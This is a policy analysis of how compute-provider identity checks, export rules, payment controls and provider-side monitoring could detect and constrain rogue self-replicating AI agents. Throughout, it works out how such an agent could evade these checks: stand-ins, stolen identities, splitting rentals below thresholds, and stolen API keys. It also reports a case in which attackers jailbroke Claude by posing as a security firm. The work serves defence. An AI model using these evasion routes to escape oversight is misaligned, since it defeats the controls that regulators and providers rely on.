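*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out a detailed version of the procedure, adapted from the rules for US banks. The customer first submits documents. A company gives its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. The provider also collects the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of key staff and owners.

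The owners who matter are the "beneficial" ones, the people who really control or profit from a company, whoever's name is on the account. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which is any individual who exercises substantial control over the company or owns or controls at least 25% of it. A rogue agent would probably find this the most awkward question on the form. A company renting servers on its behalf might have genuine papers and a genuine director, but nobody it listed would be giving the orders.

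The provider then compares the answers with government registries at home and abroad. This is a stronger check than inspecting a document, because a forger would also have to match or alter the official record. The customer also states what it wants the computing power for and, where relevant, who will rent it second-hand. The stated purpose is harder to verify, because training a model and running one both use a lot of computing power, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest starting with what the provider knows from the order, such as how many processors the customer wants and how they will be connected.

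After the account opens, the provider keeps watching for a jump in usage or a pattern that does not fit the customer's stated purpose. Unlike provider-side detection, this monitoring uses only billing data. The provider reports any customer who matches a profile the government has defined as high-risk, and the government can order the provider to pause or end the service. Most of the warning signs Egan and Heim list concern sanctions lists or ties to particular countries. One that could fit a rogue agent is an unclear source of funds. In that case, the provider might demand an explanation and cut off a customer who has none.

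### The 2023 proposal and its threshold

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require this full procedure only for customers who use about as much compute as it takes to train a leading AI model. They measured compute by the customer's total number of floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. They suggested a starting threshold of roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the most capable models. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they could work out the total without seeing any of the customer's data.

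Providers learn a customer's total compute use only as it accumulates, so they would set warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and complete the check before the customer reached it. A customer who reached the threshold before the check was complete would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either very little compute or an enormous amount. Orders near the threshold cost tens of millions of dollars and usually involved a sales team, so providers would know about them in advance.

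The design was meant to track who was developing powerful models and to find out whether organisations linked to the Chinese military were renting chips they could not buy. It is economical for that purpose, since in 2023 it would have covered only a handful of models, and a company that can pay $50 million to train a model can afford the paperwork. But Egan and Heim left the compute used to run models out of their scope.

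They discuss rogue replication in a footnote, where they imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out compute to copy itself, and say providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. But their threshold would exempt nearly all such customers from the check.

In 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify and record the identity of people applying for accounts, as a measure against cyberattacks. Egan and Heim suggest combining that scheme with the threshold-based one, so that everybody gets a light check and customers above the threshold get the full one. This would be more useful against rogue replication than the threshold-based scheme alone, because the light check would provide most of the protection.

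### From billing checks to export rules

When Egan and Heim wrote, US law did not require cloud providers to verify customers before giving them advanced compute. Providers' own checks are mostly meant to prevent fraud and ensure payment, so a working payment card and some contact details can be enough for a small order. These checks establish that someone will pay the bill, but a well-funded AI agent could pay it too.

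In January 2024, Commerce acted on the 2021 order by proposing a rule for US cloud providers and their foreign resellers. The rule would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. A draft bill dated 11 January 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026) would also have required US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers, and to notify intelligence agencies about certain ones. This suggests that no final version of the 2024 rule was in force by then.

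Both plans covered only foreign customers. A provider would still have to find out which customers are foreign, and an agent could avoid the check if its stand-in were American or passed for American.

Other US measures have come from export control, the laws governing which technology can be sent abroad. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, advised in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country.

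Congress has tried to close this gap. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill* describes the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it still needs Senate approval. Three days later, the Commerce Department published conditions for selling certain AI chips to China in the Federal Register (2026). One condition requires the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

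In June, House members Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced the Cloud Security Act, which U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) records as introduced on 30 June. Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) presents it as a response to the same rental gap. It is less clear whether the bill would require identity checks. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would allow cloud providers to report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* describes mandatory KYC rules, but in a bill that did not yet have a title, so it may be about an earlier text such as the January draft. Permission to report helps only if a provider already suspects misuse, and a provider that doesn't check identities may have little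 reason to suspect anything.

The newest measure, which Commerce published on 19 November 2026, is already in force because it is an interim final rule, a type that takes effect before the public has commented. V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers* summarised it as a duty on data centres abroad to identify their end users. Commerce's own text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes a licence requirement for chip exports. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will supply a significant volume of compute to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. To comply, data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including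 on direct and indirect ownership.

The limit for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has bought the chips. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence. The limit may still change, because Commerce is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

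These rules are meant only to stop companies from getting round existing chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries, as Commerce states in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A rogue agent has no headquarters, and if it rents through a Dutch company with Dutch owners, the November rule does not require a licence, however much compute it uses. The rule could still help indirectly, because a data centre has to check who owns all its large customers to find out which have Chinese parent companies.

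Rules elsewhere do not fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the resulting duties fall on the model's developer, not the company renting out the processors. Britain preferred light regulation in 2023, and Egan and Heim expected it to be particularly sensitive to the burden of a know-your-customer scheme. China comes closer to a universal check. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires companies to verify users' real identities for services such as internet access and domain names, and large Chinese cloud companies require customers renting servers on the mainland to register their real names when they open an account, whatever the size of the order.

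### How much compute a rogue copy needs

Suppose an agent wants to run one copy of a trillion-parameter open-weight model for a month. Several open-weight models are about this large. The weights alone take up two terabytes, which would fill 25 of Nvidia's H100s, widely rented AI processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Four standard servers with eight processors each would hold the model and leave some working memory.

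An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second on two-byte numbers, and 30 days have about 2.6 million seconds. Even if all 32 processors ran at full speed without a break, the month's total would be:

32 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.3 × 10²² operations

Training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to outside estimates. The copy would therefore use about 0.4% of Egan and Heim's threshold in a month. It would set off the first warning after ten years and reach the threshold after twenty. Actual use would be lower, because a processor generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

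The November limit measures the computing power a customer has available at one time, not how much it has used. It applies to running models as well as training them. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the 32 processors come to roughly 506,000, or 4% of the limit. The following table shows how many copies an agent could run before reaching either limit. It assumes the November rule applies, though the rule would cover only customers with certain parent companies.

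| Threshold | H100 processors needed to reach it | Copies of a trillion-parameter model (32 processors each) | Copies of a 30-billion-parameter model (one processor each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 proposal: about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in total | about 7,700 at full speed for a month | about 240 | about 7,700 |
| November 2026 rule: 12 million units at one time | about 760 | 24 | about 760 |

At an assumed price of $2.50 per processor-hour, the large copy would cost about $58,000 a month to run and the small one $1,800. Customers can place orders of that size without going through a sales team that might ask who they are.

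Lowering the 2023 threshold would help only if it fell a long way. It would have to be at least 240 times lower to catch a single large copy within its first month, and 7,700 times lower to catch the small copy. A threshold that low would cover many universities, start-ups and ordinary businesses that run their own models. Egan and Heim rejected such a low threshold for their purposes because it would collect too much information to be useful and burden the whole industry.

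Counting operations seems to be the wrong way to trigger identity checks meant to catch rogue copies. It made sense for training, where a large total is itself the warning sign, but a single rogue copy uses an ordinary amount of compute. It would lack a real customer behind it, though, and a provider can check for one when somebody opens an account or first asks for an advanced processor. High thresholds would still be useful in one case, when an agent tries to train a much stronger successor, because it would need a lot of compute in one place and might exceed them.

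An identity check that applies only to giant customers may be cheap, but it barely lowers a rogue agent's chance of obtaining compute. A light check on every customer costs more in total but could still be better value under the cost rule for comparing measures.

### When the papers are genuine

Even a universal identity check could be fooled. AI tools have made it easy to fake convincing images of documents and faces, so an uploaded picture alone is weak evidence of who a customer is. Comparing the customer's details with an official registry exposes an invented person or company, but not a stolen identity, because those details belong to a real person.

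Human intermediaries are a more basic problem. If someone opens an account in their own name and lets an agent use it, their documents are authentic and registries will confirm them. The helper might be a paid stranger, someone who believes they are working for an ordinary employer, or whoever released the agent. In the last case the check may hardly matter, because that person can supply an identity along with the software. Identity checks therefore work best against an agent acting alone.

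Identity checks have some value even when they don't keep a rogue AI agent out, because they link the account to a named person who is answerable for it. People who know they could be questioned may refuse to help the agent.

Companies can also hide the people behind them. Egan and Heim hoped that shell companies would become less useful under a US rule, due to start in January 2024, that required companies to tell the Treasury who owns them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies created in the United States. Egan and Heim also proposed spot checks by government investigators, which are realistic for a few dozen giant customers but not for millions of small ones.

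Resellers rent processors in bulk and let them out again, so the data centre may know only the reseller and not the real users. Commerce tried to address this by covering indirect as well as direct access, but experience with Chinese customers is not encouraging. V³ Aware reports that US agencies have been investigating one intermediary, Singapore-based Megaspeed International, since 2024. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), data from the research firm SemiAnalysis show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each processor accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that is enough for roughly a million H100s. A few rented servers would be much easier to miss than those chips, which governments had strong reasons to look for and which had to be physically shipped.

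Customers can also stay below a threshold by splitting up their rentals, a tactic banks call "structuring". After US law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting their transactions between days or accounts, and Congress later had to strengthen the law against it. Splitting is inconvenient for a company training a model, which wants thousands of processors wired closely together, but not for a group of rogue copies, which can each run separately and have good reason to.

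Providers could compare records to find customers who split their rentals among several companies. US competition law may limit what rivals can tell one another, although regulators have said that sharing information about cyber threats is acceptable. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies discover which customers they have in common without revealing the others.

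The most valuable use of identity checks may be to let providers compare accounts. If an agent has to give a name, a provider that discovers one rogue copy can look for others under the same person, company or address. The checks also limit how many attempts an agent can make, because each identity becomes a scarce resource. In the invented example, an agent with 100 attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt used up an identity and the agent could find only ten, that chance would be 20%. This depends on providers telling each other which identities they have blocked.

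### Meeting the customer, or checking the chip

A provider could insist on seeing the customer in person, either at its own office or through a bank, a post office or a notary. An AI agent cannot attend, so it would have to persuade or pay somebody to go. That person would have to show a document to trained staff and perhaps appear on camera. Deceiving staff face to face is riskier than uploading a picture, and one person cannot do it hundreds of times without someone noticing. In-person checks would therefore do more to limit how many accounts an agent could open than to stop it from opening one.

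Cloud computing is a worldwide business that people use from their desks, so making every customer travel to an in-person identity check would be out of proportion to the risk. A provider might instead require one only when a new customer without any history asks for enough advanced processors to run a large model. That would do nothing about small models, which need only one advanced processor, or none if they can run on household devices.

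In-person checks also don't stop a customer from handing over the account afterwards. A physical security key, a small device that somebody must have at hand to log in, would make this a little harder. The customer would have to stay involved or give the key away, and either adds to the chance of being caught. But legitimate customers run servers unattended for months, and many would object to a system that stopped until an employee touched a key. Having the key also doesn't prove that a person decides what the servers do.

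In *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, Perlo (2026) reported in June on a proposal to build stronger security mechanisms into the most powerful AI chips to keep them from reaching China and other adversaries. Location tracking would not replace identity checks, because a chip's location does not reveal who is renting it. It could support them by helping regulators find data centres they did not know about, whose owners may not be checking their customers.

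### Privacy and cost

A full KYC file contains a customer's home address, date of birth and identity number, the details a thief would need to impersonate them. If every small customer had to provide these, a single leak could give rogue AI agents the identities that the checks were meant to keep from them. A provider could reduce this risk by having a bank or government service confirm that the customer is a real person and keeping only the confirmation, but it would then have less information to compare with other providers.

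According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole*, companies face serious legal risks if they disclose customers' content or records to the US government, which deters them from doing so. Some of these risks exist for good reason, since customers keep trade secrets and private data on rented machines. Egan and Heim's scheme avoids most of these risks by using only identities and billing records. They warn that strict rules in one country could drive customers who value privacy to providers in another.

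Banking gives some idea of the possible expense. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on financial crime compliance in 2022. These totals cover far more than identity checks, and compute providers have fewer customers than banks. But they show how expensive compliance can become when a duty covers every customer. A light check for all cloud customers would be closer to the banking model than the 2023 proposal, which affected a few large companies.

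The November rule has already been expensive. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since it came out. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. Most of the cost probably comes from turning away a large group of customers rather than from identifying them, so it should not be counted against identity checks in general.

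Providers pay for identity checks but get little of the benefit, because a rogue copy that pays its bills does no obvious harm to its host. Voluntary checks are therefore likely to stay light, and even legal duties may achieve little until somebody enforces them. US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, and more customers looked for ways to avoid being reported.

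## Monitoring payments and accounts

Laws against money laundering already require banks and payment companies to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. Most compute providers have no such duties. These controls could stop a rogue AI agent from receiving money or paying for servers, but not from using stolen compute.

### From opening an account to freezing it

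To open a bank account, an agent would need a stand-in or a false identity, just as it would to pass a compute provider's identity check. The bank's software then compares each transaction with the customer's stated business and past behaviour. It might flag a sudden jump in volume, or money that leaves as soon as it arrives. A rogue copy's main expense, its cloud bill, would probably not trigger either alert. At the prices assumed earlier, a small copy costs about $1,800 a month to run, and businesses of every size pay bills like that.

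If staff cannot explain an alert, they send a suspicious activity report to the authorities. US banks generally have 30 days to file it and must not tell the customer. The report does not stop payments by itself, so an agent could keep renting servers for weeks while investigators decide what to do.

Freezing the agent's account is more direct. A bank can close an account under its own terms, and a court can order the bank to hold the money. The effect depends on how much money the agent has elsewhere. If it has none, it loses its servers soon after the next bill goes unpaid. With $5,400 in a second account, it could run a small copy for another three months. Unlike a refusal to open an account, a freeze affects copies that are already running, so it hardens the persistence step as well as the money step.

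### Where cryptocurrency becomes ordinary money

An agent that keeps its money in cryptocurrency normally needs a company to exchange the coins for dollars. Exchanges and companies that hold wallets for customers must follow anti-money-laundering rules, as Arnold (2026) explains in *Algorithms of Evasion*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI. Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so an exchange can check whether incoming coins have passed through a wallet investigators have linked to a crime.

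These checks can be too slow. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 and laundered some $160 million of it within 48 hours. An agent could also avoid exchanges if its host accepts cryptocurrency. But the host still has to pay for electricity and staff, so it probably converts the cryptocurrency to ordinary money itself. Regulators could require exchanges to ask such hosts how they identify their own customers, which would serve as an indirect identity check on whoever buys compute.

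A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Stablecoins give defenders another option because the largest issuers can freeze their coins in any wallet, including one whose key only the agent holds. The GENIUS Act became US law in July 2025 and takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. It requires issuers to be able to freeze coins when lawfully ordered to, and places issuers under the same anti-money-laundering law as banks. The European Union has regulated stablecoin issuers since June 2024, and its transition period for existing crypto companies without a licence ended on 1 July 2026.

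An issuer can freeze a rogue agent's coins only if somebody tells it which wallet to freeze. The issuer usually knows who buys coins from it and who redeems them, but not everyone who holds them in between.

### Registering agents that pay

Technology companies have built payment systems for AI agents. With x402, which the exchange Coinbase launched in 2025, a website replies to an agent's request with a price, and the agent resends the request with a stablecoin payment attached. The agent needs a funded wallet but no account with the seller. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same year, adds a signed record of what a user has authorised the agent to buy. That record is more useful against rogue agents because it links the purchase to someone who can be asked about it.

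Under one proposal, financial companies would let only certified or registered agents open accounts or make payments above a threshold, and would run similar checks when an agent converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Lawmakers could extend the requirement to decentralised platforms, which no single company runs. Small platforms might ignore it, but larger ones, where an agent could trade more money, would be more likely to comply. Arnold recommends that international organisations develop "know-your-API" standards for agents that access financial systems. (An API is the interface through which one program uses another.) He also wants the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, to recommend that countries assess their vulnerability to autonomous agents.

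A register would have to link each agent to a person or company responsible for it, and let the registrar withdraw approval. A rogue agent has no such owner, but it could pose as a human customer, since a bank cannot easily tell whether a person or a program is using an online account. Registration would therefore add little at an ordinary bank, which has to identify its customers anyway. It would matter more in systems like x402, where a seller may know nothing about the buyer except that it can pay.

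The threshold would also have to apply to an agent's total spending over a period rather than to single payments. At $2.50 per processor-hour, an agent paying by the hour would pay $2.50 at a time for a small copy and $80 for a copy of a trillion-parameter model. A limit of $1,000 a month would catch both, while the same limit on single payments would miss them. But a monthly limit would work only if somebody could add up the payments from all of an agent's wallets, and an agent can create any number of wallets.

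### How spammers came to depend on a few banks

The best evidence that a payment bottleneck can work comes from junk email. Around 2010, much of it advertised unlicensed medicines, replica watches and pirated software. The senders usually worked on commission for an "affiliate programme", a business that ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. Like rogue replication, each sale depended on several steps, for which the seller needed a web address, a server, a bank willing to accept card payments on its behalf, and a supplier.

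In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the step in selling goods through spam that had the fewest alternatives. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the advertised sites and sorted them by affiliate programme. They then bought goods from the programmes and worked with the bank that had issued their cards to identify the banks that received the payments. The 76 purchases they could trace went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by the volume of spam for each programme. The weighting assumes that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, and the purchases were consistent with this, with two exceptions.

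A concentrated service was a bottleneck only if it was also hard to replace. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses, but a new address could cost less than a dollar. Replacing a bank took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept spammers as customers. Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggested that US banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. They expected that, with a modest number of test purchases, defenders could update a blacklist faster than sellers could find new banks. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned against concluding that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

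### What happened when the card networks acted

The card networks soon provided a test. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeits, and that November brand owners began a campaign to report particular sellers. They made test purchases and reported them to the card networks, which identified the sellers' banks and told the banks to act or face fines. None of this needed a new law, and Krebs on Security (2012) contrasted it with the Stop Online Piracy Act, a US bill that would have given authorities broader powers against such sites.

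*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tracked 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes for about two years. The researchers attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the seller's account disappeared within 30 days. They then looked at where the programme's next sale went through, and compared accounts that had drawn complaints with accounts that had gone out of use without any.

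| Next sale after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but these figures are weak evidence that complaints drove sellers out of business. The difference between 18% and 21% is too small to mean much in a sample of this size. The result also varied by product. After a complaint, the researchers could make no further purchase in 6 of 16 software cases but only 4 of 32 pharmacy cases, a lower share than for pharmacy accounts without complaints.

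Changing banks was still expensive. Banks that accept risky sellers commonly hold back about 10% of revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, and a seller who loses the account may forfeit that money, which in many cases exceeds $1 million. Software sellers were hurt most. One affiliate programme told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for another bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all such programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to a single software company, which complained about every programme and targeted each new account as it appeared. At least two programmes survived by dropping that company's products.

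The campaign may have been less effective than it looks. A Latvian bank that several software sellers used was caught up in a banking crisis the same month. Some sellers had also learned to recognise test purchases, so a refused order did not always mean that the seller had lost its bank.

The sellers also adapted in other ways. Some pharmacies began asking new customers for identity documents, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Others misdescribed their sales to the card networks. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy transactions carried the correct category, but by the last two months of the study close to 70% carried a false one. Attempts to switch to PayPal or Bitcoin mostly failed. By 2016, according to McCoy (2016), specialist companies were selling counterfeit shops card processing designed to survive complaints.

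Cutting off payments also works only if the companies that control them are willing to do it. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* found Visa and Mastercard strikingly permissive towards companies accused of defrauding consumers. In the spam campaign, brand owners had a strong commercial reason to keep complaining, but it is not obvious who would keep complaining about rogue agents.

### Receiving money and paying suppliers

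The comparison between spammers and rogue agents is weakest on the direction of payment. Spammers had to collect small sums from thousands of ordinary people, who wanted to pay by card. At one large online pharmacy, cards brought in over 95% of revenue. Bitcoin failed as a replacement largely because customers did not know how to use it or could buy elsewhere. A rogue agent mainly needs to pay a few suppliers, and it can choose ones that accept whatever money it has.

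A rogue agent's income may not have to go through a bottleneck either, since it could come from one client or from theft. *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025) models how criminals decide whether to launder money, and includes the value of spending dirty income directly. That value could be high for an agent that wants only computing power, because it can spend stolen coins with any host that accepts them. A drug dealer, by contrast, eventually wants a house or a car and has to explain where the money came from.

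Spammers were also easy to find because they advertised, so anyone could buy from them and see which bank received the payment. Test purchases would also work on an agent that sold to the public, and it would depend on card payments as much as the spammers did. They would not reveal an agent that lives on savings or works for a single client.

The payment companies that serve careless compute providers might be a closer equivalent to the spammers' banks. A host that rents processors to anyone collects from many customers, so losing card payments would hurt it. Card networks could make identity checks a condition of service, though this would put less pressure on hosts paid mainly in cryptocurrency.

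### How much criminal money the controls catch

The wider record of anti-money-laundering controls is less encouraging than the spam campaign. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol concludes that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. By his estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of some $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion. In *Ron Pol details his research*, he cites higher earlier estimates of 0.2% from the United Nations in 2011 and 1.1% from Europol in 2016.

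The total amount of money laundered is uncertain. According to Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?*, the most widely quoted estimate dates from 1998 and puts it at 2% to 5% of the world economy, or $800 billion to $2 trillion in 2025. Pol's $3 billion is between 0.15% and 0.4% of that, so the share would probably still be small with a better estimate of the total.

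More seriously, the share of money seized may be the wrong measure. Policymakers and prosecutors around the European Union disagreed about what the controls are for when Ferwerda (2018) asked them, with answers ranging from fighting drug crime and tax evasion to complying with FATF's recommendations. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that controls also work by forcing criminals to use expensive alternatives. It cites a study of six Dutch police cases in which traffickers paid 10–15% to have cash smuggled to Colombia, when a bank transfer would have cost about 0.5%. Readers objected that six cases may not be typical and that the fees went to other criminals. The second objection matters less for rogue agents, because an agent that pays a smuggler still has less money to spend on servers.

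Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, review the research and find no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. This is consistent with the Dutch figures, since controls can impose a cost that does not grow, but it suggests that adding more rules of the same kind may not raise that cost much. Nazzari and Reuter blame rich countries that have not applied important parts of the system, regulators who supervise it poorly and major banks that repeatedly break the rules. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) cites TD Bank, which pleaded guilty to conspiracy in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. It also reports FATF's own finding that strong compliance did not necessarily reduce illegal activity.

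The controls do help investigators. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarises the review, says that suspicious activity reports in the United States often support cases against drug traffickers, people smugglers and others who launder large sums. The controls could also help against rogue agents, because once a host had found one copy, records of who paid for its server could lead investigators to other servers.

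### What a 15% cost would do to an agent

Payment controls could slow replication even if nobody seized any money, because avoiding them could be expensive. Suppose an agent earns $2,500 a month and runs one small copy for $1,800. It saves $700 a month, enough to pay for the first month of a second copy after about two and a half months. If avoiding payment controls costs it 15% of its income, it saves only $325 a month, and the second copy takes about five and a half months. An agent earning $2,000 a month would go from a $200 monthly profit to a $100 monthly loss, and would eventually have to shut down.

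The effect therefore depends on how profitable the agent is. With an income of $10,000 a month, the same 15% would reduce its savings from $8,200 to $6,700, still enough to pay for several new copies every month. Payment controls look most useful against the agents that Qu and colleagues consider typical today, which struggle to cover their costs. They will become less useful if agents get better at earning money, unless the controls can cut off income instead of just reducing it.

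### Lawful earnings and wrongly frozen accounts

Money-laundering controls are designed to detect signs of crime, but an AI agent may be able to earn its income without committing one. If it writes software for a client and spends the fee on servers, its account looks like that of any small software business. The only problem is that an AI controls the account, which transaction monitoring is poorly suited to detect.

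People may even give an agent money knowingly. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 to Truth Terminal, an experimental chatbot with a following on social media. An anonymous admirer then created a cryptocurrency connected with the chatbot and sent some to its wallet, and the chatbot's posts helped raise the value of its holdings to over $1 million on paper. Truth Terminal's creator remained in charge, so it was not rogue, but a bank watching for stolen funds would have had no reason to object to Andreessen's gift.

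Payments to an unlawful worker can also look like ordinary wages. North Korean IT workers have used AI tools to get remote jobs at more than 320 companies, and their salaries came from real employers for real work. They still needed helpers in the United States to keep the laptops their employers sent, so investigators had people and premises to look for. An AI agent working remotely under a borrowed identity might need similar helpers, and an employer or the police would be more likely than a bank to find them.

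If banks treated every account that seems automated as suspicious, they would flag many honest businesses that use payment software and, increasingly, AI agents. Rogue agents are so rare by comparison that even an accurate alarm would mostly flag legitimate customers. A wrongly frozen account can leave a business unable to pay its staff or cloud bill. Banks worried about penalties sometimes drop whole groups of customers. Global Anticorruption Blog notes that financial institutions commonly cut ties with certain low-income countries to reduce their risk, and that South Sudan has had trouble getting international finance because it cannot meet FATF's recommendations.

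A temporary hold would do less damage than a freeze. When an account looked automated and its owner had little history, the bank could delay large outgoing payments for a day and ask the owner to confirm them in a branch or on a video call. Most honest owners could do this with some annoyance, but an agent would need a human helper each time.

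## Detecting AI agents from the provider's side

Provider-side detection relies on what a customer does rather than who the customer is, so it could find an agent that passes identity and payment checks by opening an account in someone else's name and paying every bill. It mainly makes persistence harder, which is the step where agents still seem weakest.

Three kinds of company could detect AI agents. The company that serves the model can read the prompts an agent sends and the replies it gets. A cloud host can see how hard its processors are working, where network traffic goes and whether the customer pays. A website can see only what the agent does there and how it identifies itself.

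### What the model company sees

A software-only copy sends all its decisions to the model company, so that company has the best view of what the copy is doing. Detection usually begins with classifiers, programs that score requests for signs of misuse. If a request scores high, the company can block it at once or refer the account to investigators, who review its history and decide whether to close it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic found through automated safeguards and investigators, and closed for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

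The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The group had split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and had told Claude it was helping a security firm test defences. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation made several requests a second, which confirmed that a human wasn't typing them.

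After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent, closing accounts as it found them and warning the victims. People sometimes describe those ten days as the time detection took, but Anthropic did not say how long the campaign had been running before it was detected.

Later cases suggest that misuse can last for weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, several of which used stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a model. One group of extortionists used a victim's key for about three weeks, and a lone political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. These are periods of use, not measured detection times, but they seem long compared with the attacks. In one intrusion, the extortionists went from a single stolen code to full control of a company's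 cloud systems in roughly three hours.

A stolen key also makes the activity look like the real owner's. A rogue agent with such a key could use the model without money or an identity of its own, and the model company might trust it more than it would a new customer. The owner may be the first to notice, when an unexpectedly large bill arrives.

Even when a provider is examining the right account, single requests can be a poor guide. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis of the spying campaign by the security company Irregular, argues that the sequence of requests is what reveals an attack, because individually reasonable steps add up to wider coverage of a target and deeper access. Counting suspicious techniques would not have been enough either. The spies used 30, compared with a median of 16 among the 832 accounts, but Guru and colleagues rated several accounts that used more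 than 30 as low-risk. The spies stood out because they had built software to chain the steps together. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught, so the ones it missed may look different.

Sequences are also easy to break up. Irregular points out that attackers can divide their work between several model companies, so that each company sees only a fragment. It suggests that companies slow, flag or freeze accounts whose use starts to look like a campaign, and limit how much high-impact work one account can do. Slowing an account limits what an agent can do during the investigation, and does less damage than closing it if the suspicion is wrong.

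All these cases involved people directing AI to commit crimes. A rogue agent that earned money by writing software would mostly send ordinary programming requests. Requests about its own upkeep, such as renting servers and installing copies of itself, would be more revealing, but engineers who deploy AI agents for their employers send similar ones. The model company might notice that no person ever seems to give the account instructions, but that is also true of many legitimate automated services.

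### What a cloud host sees

A host doesn't normally read what customers keep on their machines, so it relies on processor load, network traffic, billing records and complaints from other companies. None of these is likely to expose a copy that only runs a language model, because many customers rent AI processors for that purpose. A host is more likely to detect a copy that also does something else, such as probing other computers or mining cryptocurrency.

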